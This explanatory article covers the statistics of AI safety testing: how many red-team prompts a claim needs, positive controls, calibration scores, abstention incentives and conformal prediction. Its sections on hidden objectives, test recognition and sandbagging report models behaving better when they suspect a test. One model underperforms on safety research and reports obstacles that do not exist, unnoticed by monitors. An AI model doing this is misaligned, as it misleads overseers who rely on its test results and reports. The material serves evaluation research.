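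With harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same clean test gives a ratio of 0.77, and the clinic's probability that it has the worse assistant would fall only from 50 to 44 percent. The worse assistant would pass such a test 59 percent of the time and the better one 77 percent, so a pass is only weak evidence. As harm becomes rarer, both assistants pass almost every time and the ratio approaches 1, the point at which a pass gives no evidence. For small rates the logarithm of the ratio is about $-n(p_1-p_0)$, so when harm is ten times rarer, the test needs about ten times as many prompts to give equally strong evidence.

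Kaur uses this to calculate how many independent prompts, all with clean results, a tester needs to support a given claim. "False certification" here means a clean result from a system that actually has the elevated rate.

| Claim | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification stays below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
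| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is plenty for a harm that occurs 1 percent of the time. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it is enough only for the weakest claim in the table, and at 0.01 percent it is far too few. Comparing two models takes more prompts than certifying one. A tester would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent.

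How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Someone who considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts at even odds that the system is unsafe, needs those odds to fall by a factor of 100 before releasing it. If they had started at odds of 1 to 9, a factor of about 11 would be enough.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift belief within a fixed budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises relying on other evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. Testers can sometimes count a more common event, such as any answer that omits the bleeding warning, but a clean result is then direct evidence only about omissions.

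### One failure against none

Now suppose one of the 520 prompts produces a harmful answer. The table shows how each result changes the odds of the elevated rate, where the acceptable rate is again half the elevated rate.

| Elevated rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | ÷ 13.7 | ÷ 6.8 |
| 0.5% | ÷ 3.7 | ÷ 1.8 |
| 0.1% | ÷ 1.3 | × 1.5 |
| 0.01% | ÷ 1.03 | × 1.9 |

The clean result is stronger evidence than the single failure if the elevated rate is above 0.133 percent, and weaker evidence if the rate is below that. This threshold falls as the number of prompts rises.

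Kaur describes the clean result as "outweighing" the failure at higher rates, which is easy to misread as meaning that the two results conflict there. At a rate of 1 percent, a tester would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is also evidence against that rate. The two results conflict only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27 percent.

The comparison also covers only how common the harm is. If the clinic wants to know whether its assistant can give the dangerous answer at all, a reproduced failure is nearly conclusive. A clean test is almost no evidence that it can't, because an assistant that fails very rarely would usually pass too.

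### Campaigns and positive controls

Those calculations treat each prompt as a separate trial. When a red-teamer reads every answer before writing the next message, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If the tester starts from a bad idea, all 100 messages may pursue it. A second trial means starting again with a different tester, or at least with nothing carried over.

Counting each message in a red-team campaign as an independent trial can make the upper bound on the failure rate far too low. A hundred independent prompts without a failure put that bound at about 3 percent, but one unsuccessful campaign of 100 messages is compatible with a success rate of up to 95 percent for campaigns of that kind.

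A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it would probably have found the fault. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe assistant and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio has the same form as before, with $q_1$ and $q_0$ replacing the harm rates. If $q_1$ is 90 percent and $q_0$ is 10 percent, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the assistant is unsafe by 9. At a harm rate of 0.1 percent, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to do the same.

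If the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable assistants, its failure divides the odds that the assistant is unsafe by only 1.5. Five such failures are weaker evidence than one failure of a campaign that distinguishes safe assistants from unsafe ones. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a procedure informative. Kaur chose these numbers as an illustration, and no one has measured them for a real procedure.

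To estimate $q_1$, testers need a positive control, a system they know has the fault. The clinic could make a copy of its assistant that drops the warning whenever a patient mentions a doctor, and give it to red-teamers who don't know what is wrong with it. If nine out of ten campaigns find the fault, the estimate is 90 percent, although with so few campaigns the 95 percent interval runs from about 56 to nearly 100 percent. The clinic could estimate $q_0$ by running campaigns against a copy it considers acceptable.

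Kaur says that developers routinely build models with known faults but almost never report how often their tests catch those faults. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones, in which case the catch rate would overstate the test's sensitivity.

### Prompts that resemble one another

Fixed prompts are often not independent, because their writers produce many rewordings of the same request. An assistant that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$. This is the formula that reduced nine model judges to about two votes, but $m$ is now the average number of prompts in a group and $\rho$ the correlation between results in the same group. If the 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the prompts are equivalent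 to about 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 2 percent instead of 0.57 percent. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends that published bounds use a statistical model that includes the grouping, such as the beta-binomial.

Repeated responses to one prompt cause the same problem. In 2023, Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the rate is 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

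Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640, but did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count as harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent. This is the rate that matters to users, because they receive responses, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate it exactly from the published figures.

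### What testers should report

Kaur proposes that testers complete a 22-entry form for each kind of harm before the result goes into a safety case, the structured argument for releasing a system. Testers would state the threat model, the attack method, the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, and the correlation between related prompts. They would also give one upper bound that ignores the correlation and another that allows for it.

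On the form, testers also record the success rates against a positive control and an acceptable system, the resulting likelihood ratio, and the smallest difference the test was designed to detect. Other entries cover how closely the prompts resemble real use and how the system handles rewordings and new kinds of attack. In the last entry, testers should state whether the harm may be too rare for any practical test to detect and, if so, name the other evidence they rely on.

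For the clinic, "we observed no harmful answers" would become something like "no failures in 520 prompts written from 21 templates, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57 percent if the prompts were independent and roughly 2 percent if they were not". Kaur also wants testers to choose the harms, detectable failure rates and pass criteria in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

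Most of this information exists by the time a test ends. But in nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one result that gave both exact numbers for a harm rate, and none that reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

### How far to trust the calculation

Kaur's analysis is a single-author preprint. The mathematics is easy to check, so the assumptions deserve more attention. Kaur assumes that the acceptable rate of harm is half the elevated rate. If "acceptable" meant no harm at all, lowering the odds tenfold at a 1 percent rate would take 230 prompts instead of 458. Kaur also had to assume the harm rates, since published estimates for advanced models are scarce. Even with an acceptable rate of zero, a benchmark of 520 prompts is too small when the harm occurs once in 10,000 answers.

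The calculation also counts only the failures that the judge recognises. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result on 520 prompts is 1.15 percent instead of 0.57 percent.

The largest assumption is that the test resembles real use. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts match real attacks, because the questions came from ordinary use and no large public collection of attacks exists. Without some reason to think that test conditions resemble real ones, a test that finds no failures gives no upper bound on harm in use. For example, if every prompt in the clinic's test contains the word "warfarin",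 the test gives no bound on harm to patients who write "my blood thinner".

### Hidden objectives

A model could also behave well in tests because it recognises them. Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that behavioural tests such as red teaming therefore can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. In Kaur's terms, $p_1$ equals $p_0$ during the test, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many prompts are used.

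Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't check it reproducibly under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present, or measure bias and robustness against specified inputs. They object to using such tests as proof that something is absent, which they say laws and official guidance increasingly do.

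Seth and Sankarapu also want developers to let outsiders examine the model's internal activity. One technique is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. In research they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But a probe can pick up something that only accompanies deception, and a developer could train a model to pass the probe's test. They consider this the strongest objection to their proposal, so they ask for three independent kinds of internal evidence. If a trial of the idea fails, they think governments should ask developers to support narrower claims.

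The best reply to their main argument is that a model can conceal an objective only if it can distinguish tests from real use. If it can't, it has to misbehave in some tests or behave well in use, so ordinary sampling works again. Researchers at OpenAI tried to create such conditions in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Signs that a model recognised a test were about as rare in their simulation as in real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the new rate better than one baseline in 8 of 11 comparisons and better than another in all 4.

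That is a good answer for misbehaviour that is reasonably common. It is much weaker for an objective that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances, such as when the model gains access to a particular system. A simulation of ordinary traffic may never include those circumstances, and if it does, testing still needs the sample sizes required for rare harms. Seth and Sankarapu are therefore right that testing cannot support the flat claim that a model has no hidden objective, but it can support a claim that the model misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 realistic tasks.

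They say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone.

### Models that recognise tests

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were tests. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-source developer scored highest in its family. These scores measure what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they notice unprompted.

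Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and findings conflict on whether it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task that tempts a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The study took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

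OpenAI researchers found the reverse in a larger comparison, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They measured how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming sessions. Every model respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning contained references to being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

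The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they took the warnings for malicious instructions planted to mislead them. The researchers could match tests to real sessions only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its failure rates were inaccurate.

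An error in that direction makes a system look worse than it is. The Fable 5.2 pattern is the dangerous one for a null result, because the true failure rate could be well above the upper bound. A model's remarks about being tested don't show which of the two patterns a tester is facing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

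Developers can look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't adjust the test's failure rate up or down.

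Evaluators can measure how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior by suppressing the internal signs of recognition and repeating the test. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, and in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave. Evaluators who can't see inside a model can compare its behavior in tests with its behavior in matched real use, as OpenAI did, or add and remove clues that it is being tested.

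### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. This undermines tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that a model might hold back to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

There is now evidence of models holding back, though the motive is unclear. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI researchers who gave Astra matched coding tasks under two descriptions. Astra completed about 16 percent of the hidden scoring criteria when they described the work as capabilities research and about 10 percent when they called it safety research. The researchers had first noticed the problem in real safety work, where the model abandoned working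 solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. Its written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behavior.

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, says there is no evidence that this was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50 percent larger, which fits that explanation. Whatever the cause, someone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI wrote in its system card, quoted by the news site Transformer, that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

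Positive controls are also less reliable when a model hides its capabilities. Testers may find a planted capability in 9 of 10 attempts because the control model doesn't hide it, then miss the same capability in a model that does. Adding prompts doesn't solve this. Kaur points out that if a model decides it is being tested and holds back throughout, all of its answers together reveal no more than that one decision does.

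## Confidence scores for single answers

A confidence score estimates how likely a single answer is to be right, for example 80 percent, whereas a red-team result describes how a system behaves across many questions. The clinic could show patients, such as the man on warfarin, the scores for the answers they receive, or use the scores to decide which answers a pharmacist should see first.

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, 80 percent of the answers scored at 80 percent should be correct. Checking this requires a large set of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, so it can't be done from a single answer.

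### Calibrated scores can still be useless

Suppose the clinic has $N$ marked answers. Let $q_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the clinic sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

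where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. Now suppose two assistants each answer the same ten questions and get seven right.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the seven right answers | 70% for all | 90% for six, 60% for one |
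| Confidence in the three wrong answers | 70% for all | 60% for one, 20% for two |
| ECE | 0 | 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.066 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the mistakes because every answer gets the same score. Assistant B is less well calibrated, but a pharmacist who reviewed only the four answers it scored below 80 percent would catch all three errors.

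AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assistant B's seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 20 of them and ties in the other, so the AUROC is 20.5 ÷ 21, or about 0.98.

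Poor calibration is often easy to fix. If marked answers show that an assistant is right 97 percent of the time when its confidence score is 90 percent, the clinic can relabel that score as 97 percent. Relabelling cannot fix Assistant A's scores, however.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that ECE and the Brier score are also misleading for comparing models of different accuracy. If two models claim 95 percent confidence in every answer, and one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.25, although they express confidence in the same way. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of open-weight models again after matching their accuracy in three ways. In 72 percent of 120 comparisons, at least one way of matching reversed the ranking by raw ECE. If the ECE of a clinic's assistant falls after an upgrade, the assistant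 may just be making fewer mistakes.

### Where the scores come from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods for estimating a model's confidence. The common ones use token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, or a second pass in which the model checks its own answer.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but users of closed models often can't see the probabilities. The probabilities also depend on wording. A model asked to name a painkiller might give "paracetamol" a probability of 50 percent and "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug, 40 percent. The answer "paracetamol" would score 50 percent,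 even though the model gives the drug a total probability of 90 percent. *Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reports that in one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, token probability had almost no correlation (0.035) with correctness on school mathematics problems.

Stated confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is, either in words such as "probably" or as a number. This works with any model that produces text. But the model generates the number the same way as the rest of its answer, so it may have learned which numbers sound suitable without learning how often it is right.

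Agreement requires asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. Suppose the clinic asks five times which painkiller is safest with warfarin and gets "paracetamol", "acetaminophen", "take paracetamol", "naproxen" and "ibuprofen". All five strings are different, but the first three mean the same thing. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe a common test, which puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. With groups of three, one and one, the entropy is

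$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95.$$

Five answers with five different meanings would give 1.61, and complete agreement would give 0. Grouping these answers by exact wording would also have given 1.61, making the model look more uncertain than it was.

High semantic entropy is a sign that the model is making up an answer, because invented answers tend to vary from one attempt to the next. Low entropy is less informative, since a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. Entropy can also be high when the answers differ but are all correct, as when five samples each name a different side effect of warfarin.

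In a self-check, the score is either P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is true, or a number the model gives as its confidence.

### Comparing the scores on the same questions

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these sources on 99 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. DeepSeek Flash got nine wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 got eight. The agreement score was the share of three extra sampled answers that matched the original.

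| Score | DeepSeek: Brier | ECE | AUROC | Sonnet 5: Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Self-check | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Agreement | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

Asking for a confidence score with the answer worked well for both models. As a baseline, using the model's overall accuracy as the score for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.083 for DeepSeek and 0.074 for Sonnet. DeepSeek's self-check and Sonnet's agreement score did worse than this baseline, although they still ranked answers better than chance. DeepSeek's self-check scores were too low, averaging 78 percent when 91 percent of the answers were right.

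All three extra samples repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A clinic that trusted unanimous answers would have accepted those six errors. The comparison may somewhat understate how well agreement works as a confidence score, because three samples allow only four possible scores, and Meyer and colleagues matched answers by normalised wording instead of grouping them by meaning, as semantic entropy does.

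They also kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence in two other ways, once with a paraphrased request and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. These changes moved the confidence scores of between 4 and 9 percent of answers across an 80 percent threshold. If the clinic sends every answer below 80 percent to a pharmacist, the wording of a hidden prompt would determine whether 40 to 90 of every 1,000 answers are sent. The clinic therefore has to settle on the wording before it measures calibration, and measure again if it changes the wording.

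With so few errors, the small differences in the table could easily be chance. Marking mistakes also affect the results, because a right answer marked wrong makes the model look overconfident. Automatic marking initially put the models' accuracy at 86 and 88 percent, and manual review raised it to 91 and 92 percent. In one case, the reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, and a model had correctly said eight. But Meyer and colleagues reviewed only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers marked right remain in the data.

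Good results on trivia may not carry over to other uses. *CalibraRL* (2026), which deals with systems that retrieve documents before answering, reports an ECE of 0.318 and many wrong answers with confidence above 80 percent. When Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write 100 claims for short biographies, its average confidence was 92 percent for supported claims and 83 percent for the five that Wikipedia contradicted, a difference a reader would hardly notice.

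### When a self-check is worth the extra pass

A self-check has to outperform the token probabilities the model has already calculated. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares the two for five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. It uses two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge, which consists of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which asks about things that people commonly get wrong. The table gives AUROC, using either the average or the sum of each option's token log-probabilities.

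| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: self-check | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

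On the science questions, the self-check helped Phi-2 and both Qwen models. If Qwen 7B had answered only the half of the questions with the highest confidence scores, its error rate would have been 12.1 percent using the self-check and 36.2 percent using average probability. Using the sum, the rate would have been 14.8 percent, so most of the improvement did not require a second pass.

On TruthfulQA, the sum beat the self-check for every model. TinyLlama's self-check scored well below 0.5, meaning it tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. One would expect this if self-review catches slips but repeats learned falsehoods. Phalod cautions that the two datasets differ in other ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that explanation. The models are also small and old, and Sonnet 5's self-check did much better on trivia.

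### Why a model guesses when it could abstain

A model that is unsure can abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the question on. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring benchmarks discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores 0, so even a wild guess is better than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

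Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ and abstaining earns 0. Answering pays when

$$p - (1-p)c > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With no penalty, the threshold is zero. A penalty of 1 raises it to 50 percent, a penalty of 3 to 75 percent and a penalty of 9 to 90 percent. (The 2025 paper gives 2 as the penalty for 75 percent, but its own formula gives 3.) If the clinic considers a harmful answer about warfarin 99 times as bad as a correct one is good, its assistant should answer only when it is more than 99 percent likely to be right.

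The incentive is visible in published scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time, in which each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so ranking by accuracy would have penalized all four for using the safeguard.

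Training also provides some evidence that these rewards matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

But the argument covers only errors the model is unsure about. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer isn't always a guess, since models also reproduce common human misconceptions. If the assistant is 95 percent confident that paracetamol is safe with warfarin at any dose, a penalty of 9 won't stop it from answering. Benchmarks may not be the only source of pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones. Kalai and colleagues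 also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Stating the penalty helps only if the model acts on it. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts gave a threshold and the credit for abstaining. At a threshold of 75 percent, the models abstained on an average of 20 percent of questions. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91 percent.

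With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50 to 90 percent, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious. They were already abstaining on 93 percent of questions at the lower threshold, which left little room for an increase, but the rate also barely changed in four other models that had plenty of room. Without the added line, raising the threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points. The models abstained because the prompt invited them to, largely regardless of the threshold.

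Moon also told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Two models with 14 billion parameters scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31, but this hardly affected when they abstained from their own answers.

Larger models may respond more to a stated confidence threshold. Moon notes that the four models tested by Kalai and colleagues in 2026 abstained more as the threshold rose. At 75 and 90 percent, though, each would have scored higher by abstaining from every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that even when the prompt gave no threshold, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence predicted when it would abstain. The tipping point was about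 67.5 percent, so the model evidently applied a threshold of its own.

The clinic can avoid the problem by having ordinary software compare the score with the threshold. Moon tried this with self-check scores that had been recalibrated on marked answers. At a threshold of 50 percent, the software let through 46 percent of answers, and 71 percent of those were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7 percent. The software's policy scored clearly higher under the stated rule.

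This worked because the marked answers came from the same questions. When Moon recalibrated the scores on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the 75 percent threshold did worse than abstaining on every question. A clinic would therefore need marked answers to its own patients' questions, and conformal prediction to get a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate.

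### Showing the score to patients

Even a well-calibrated score may not help the man with the headache. If the assistant reports 90 percent confidence that he can take ibuprofen, he still has to work out that a one-in-ten chance of being wrong is far too high when the mistake could cause serious bleeding. An instruction to ask a pharmacist first would be easier to act on.

Meyer and colleagues warn that people may trust a precise number too much even when it is calibrated on average, but they did not test this on users. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, even random citations made people trust answers more, which gives some reason to take the warning seriously. A score could also raise trust just by making an answer look as though someone had checked it.

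The assistant may also fail to pass on a low score. Cataneo gave the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B an outside confidence estimate of 25 percent and then asked, in ordinary conversation, how confident it was. Its answers averaged 65 percent. It gave the right figure when explicitly instructed to report the estimate. This result comes from one small model, but a clinic can easily avoid the risk by having its software print the score next to the answer.

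## Conformal prediction and guaranteed error rates

Conformal prediction calculates a threshold from labelled examples, rather than setting it by judgement as a clinic might when it sends every answer below 80 percent confidence to a pharmacist. The method guarantees an average error rate even if the model's confidence scores are badly calibrated, although poor scores make the results less useful.

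### Setting the threshold

The method is easiest to follow when a question has a fixed list of possible answers. It produces a set of answers, and the guarantee concerns coverage, the share of sets that contain the right one. If the clinic accepts an error rate $\alpha$ of 10 percent, coverage should be at least 90 percent. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a question. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
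2. Take $n$ questions with known answers that the model didn't see in training, and calculate the score of each right answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 labelled questions and $\alpha$ = 0.1, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the assistant keeps every answer to which it gives a probability of at least 15 percent. Asked which painkiller someone on warfarin should try first, it might give paracetamol 62 percent, codeine 21, ibuprofen 11 and naproxen 6, so the set would contain paracetamol and codeine.

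If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no $k$-th score, so the method has to keep every candidate. Avoiding this requires at least 9 labelled examples for an error rate of 10 percent and at least 99 for a rate of 1 percent.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, which means they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from a single stream of questions meet this condition.

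Sort the new question's right answer in with the $n$ labelled ones by score. If no two scores are equal, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ positions. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it lands in one of the first $k$. So

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If no scores are tied, coverage also stays below $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$, because rounding up adds less than one position. With 99 examples, coverage is exactly 90 percent, and ties can only raise it.

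That 90 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 questions the clinic might have drawn. About 6 percent of those sets would give a threshold with true coverage below 85 percent. A larger set of labelled examples (the calibration set) reduces this variation.

The guarantee is also an average over new questions. Suppose nine in ten questions concern common medicines and the rest concern rare ones, and the sets contain the right answer for 95 percent of the common-medicine questions but only 45 percent of the others. Average coverage is still 90 percent, but the sets miss the right answer for 55 percent of questions about rare medicines.

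### Removing claims from a long answer

Free-text answers don't come from a fixed list of candidates, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted the method to delete doubtful claims. A program splits each labelled answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. The answer's score is the highest confidence among its false claims, or zero if it has none, because a threshold at that level removes every false claim. The threshold is again the score in position $k$, and for a new answer the program keeps only the claims that score above it. By the same proof, the chance that any false claim remains is at most $\alpha$.

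Take the assistant's answer about warfarin, and suppose that the Leeds audit never took place.

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin. | 0.97 | Yes |
| Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining. | 0.93 | Yes |
| Ibuprofen makes platelets less sticky. | 0.88 | Yes |
| Paracetamol is safe with warfarin at any dose. | 0.81 | No |
| Paracetamol is less likely than ibuprofen to irritate the stomach. | 0.74 | Yes |
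| In a 2019 audit in Leeds, one in nine warfarin patients had taken ibuprofen in the past month. | 0.35 | No |

This answer would score 0.81 as a labelled example. If it were a new answer, the following claims might be removed from it, based on thresholds from 99 other answers.

| Permitted error rate | Position of the threshold | Threshold | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80th | 0.70 | Five, including the false one about paracetamol |
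| 10% | 90th | 0.85 | The three about ibuprofen |
| 5% | 95th | 0.95 | Only the bleeding risk |
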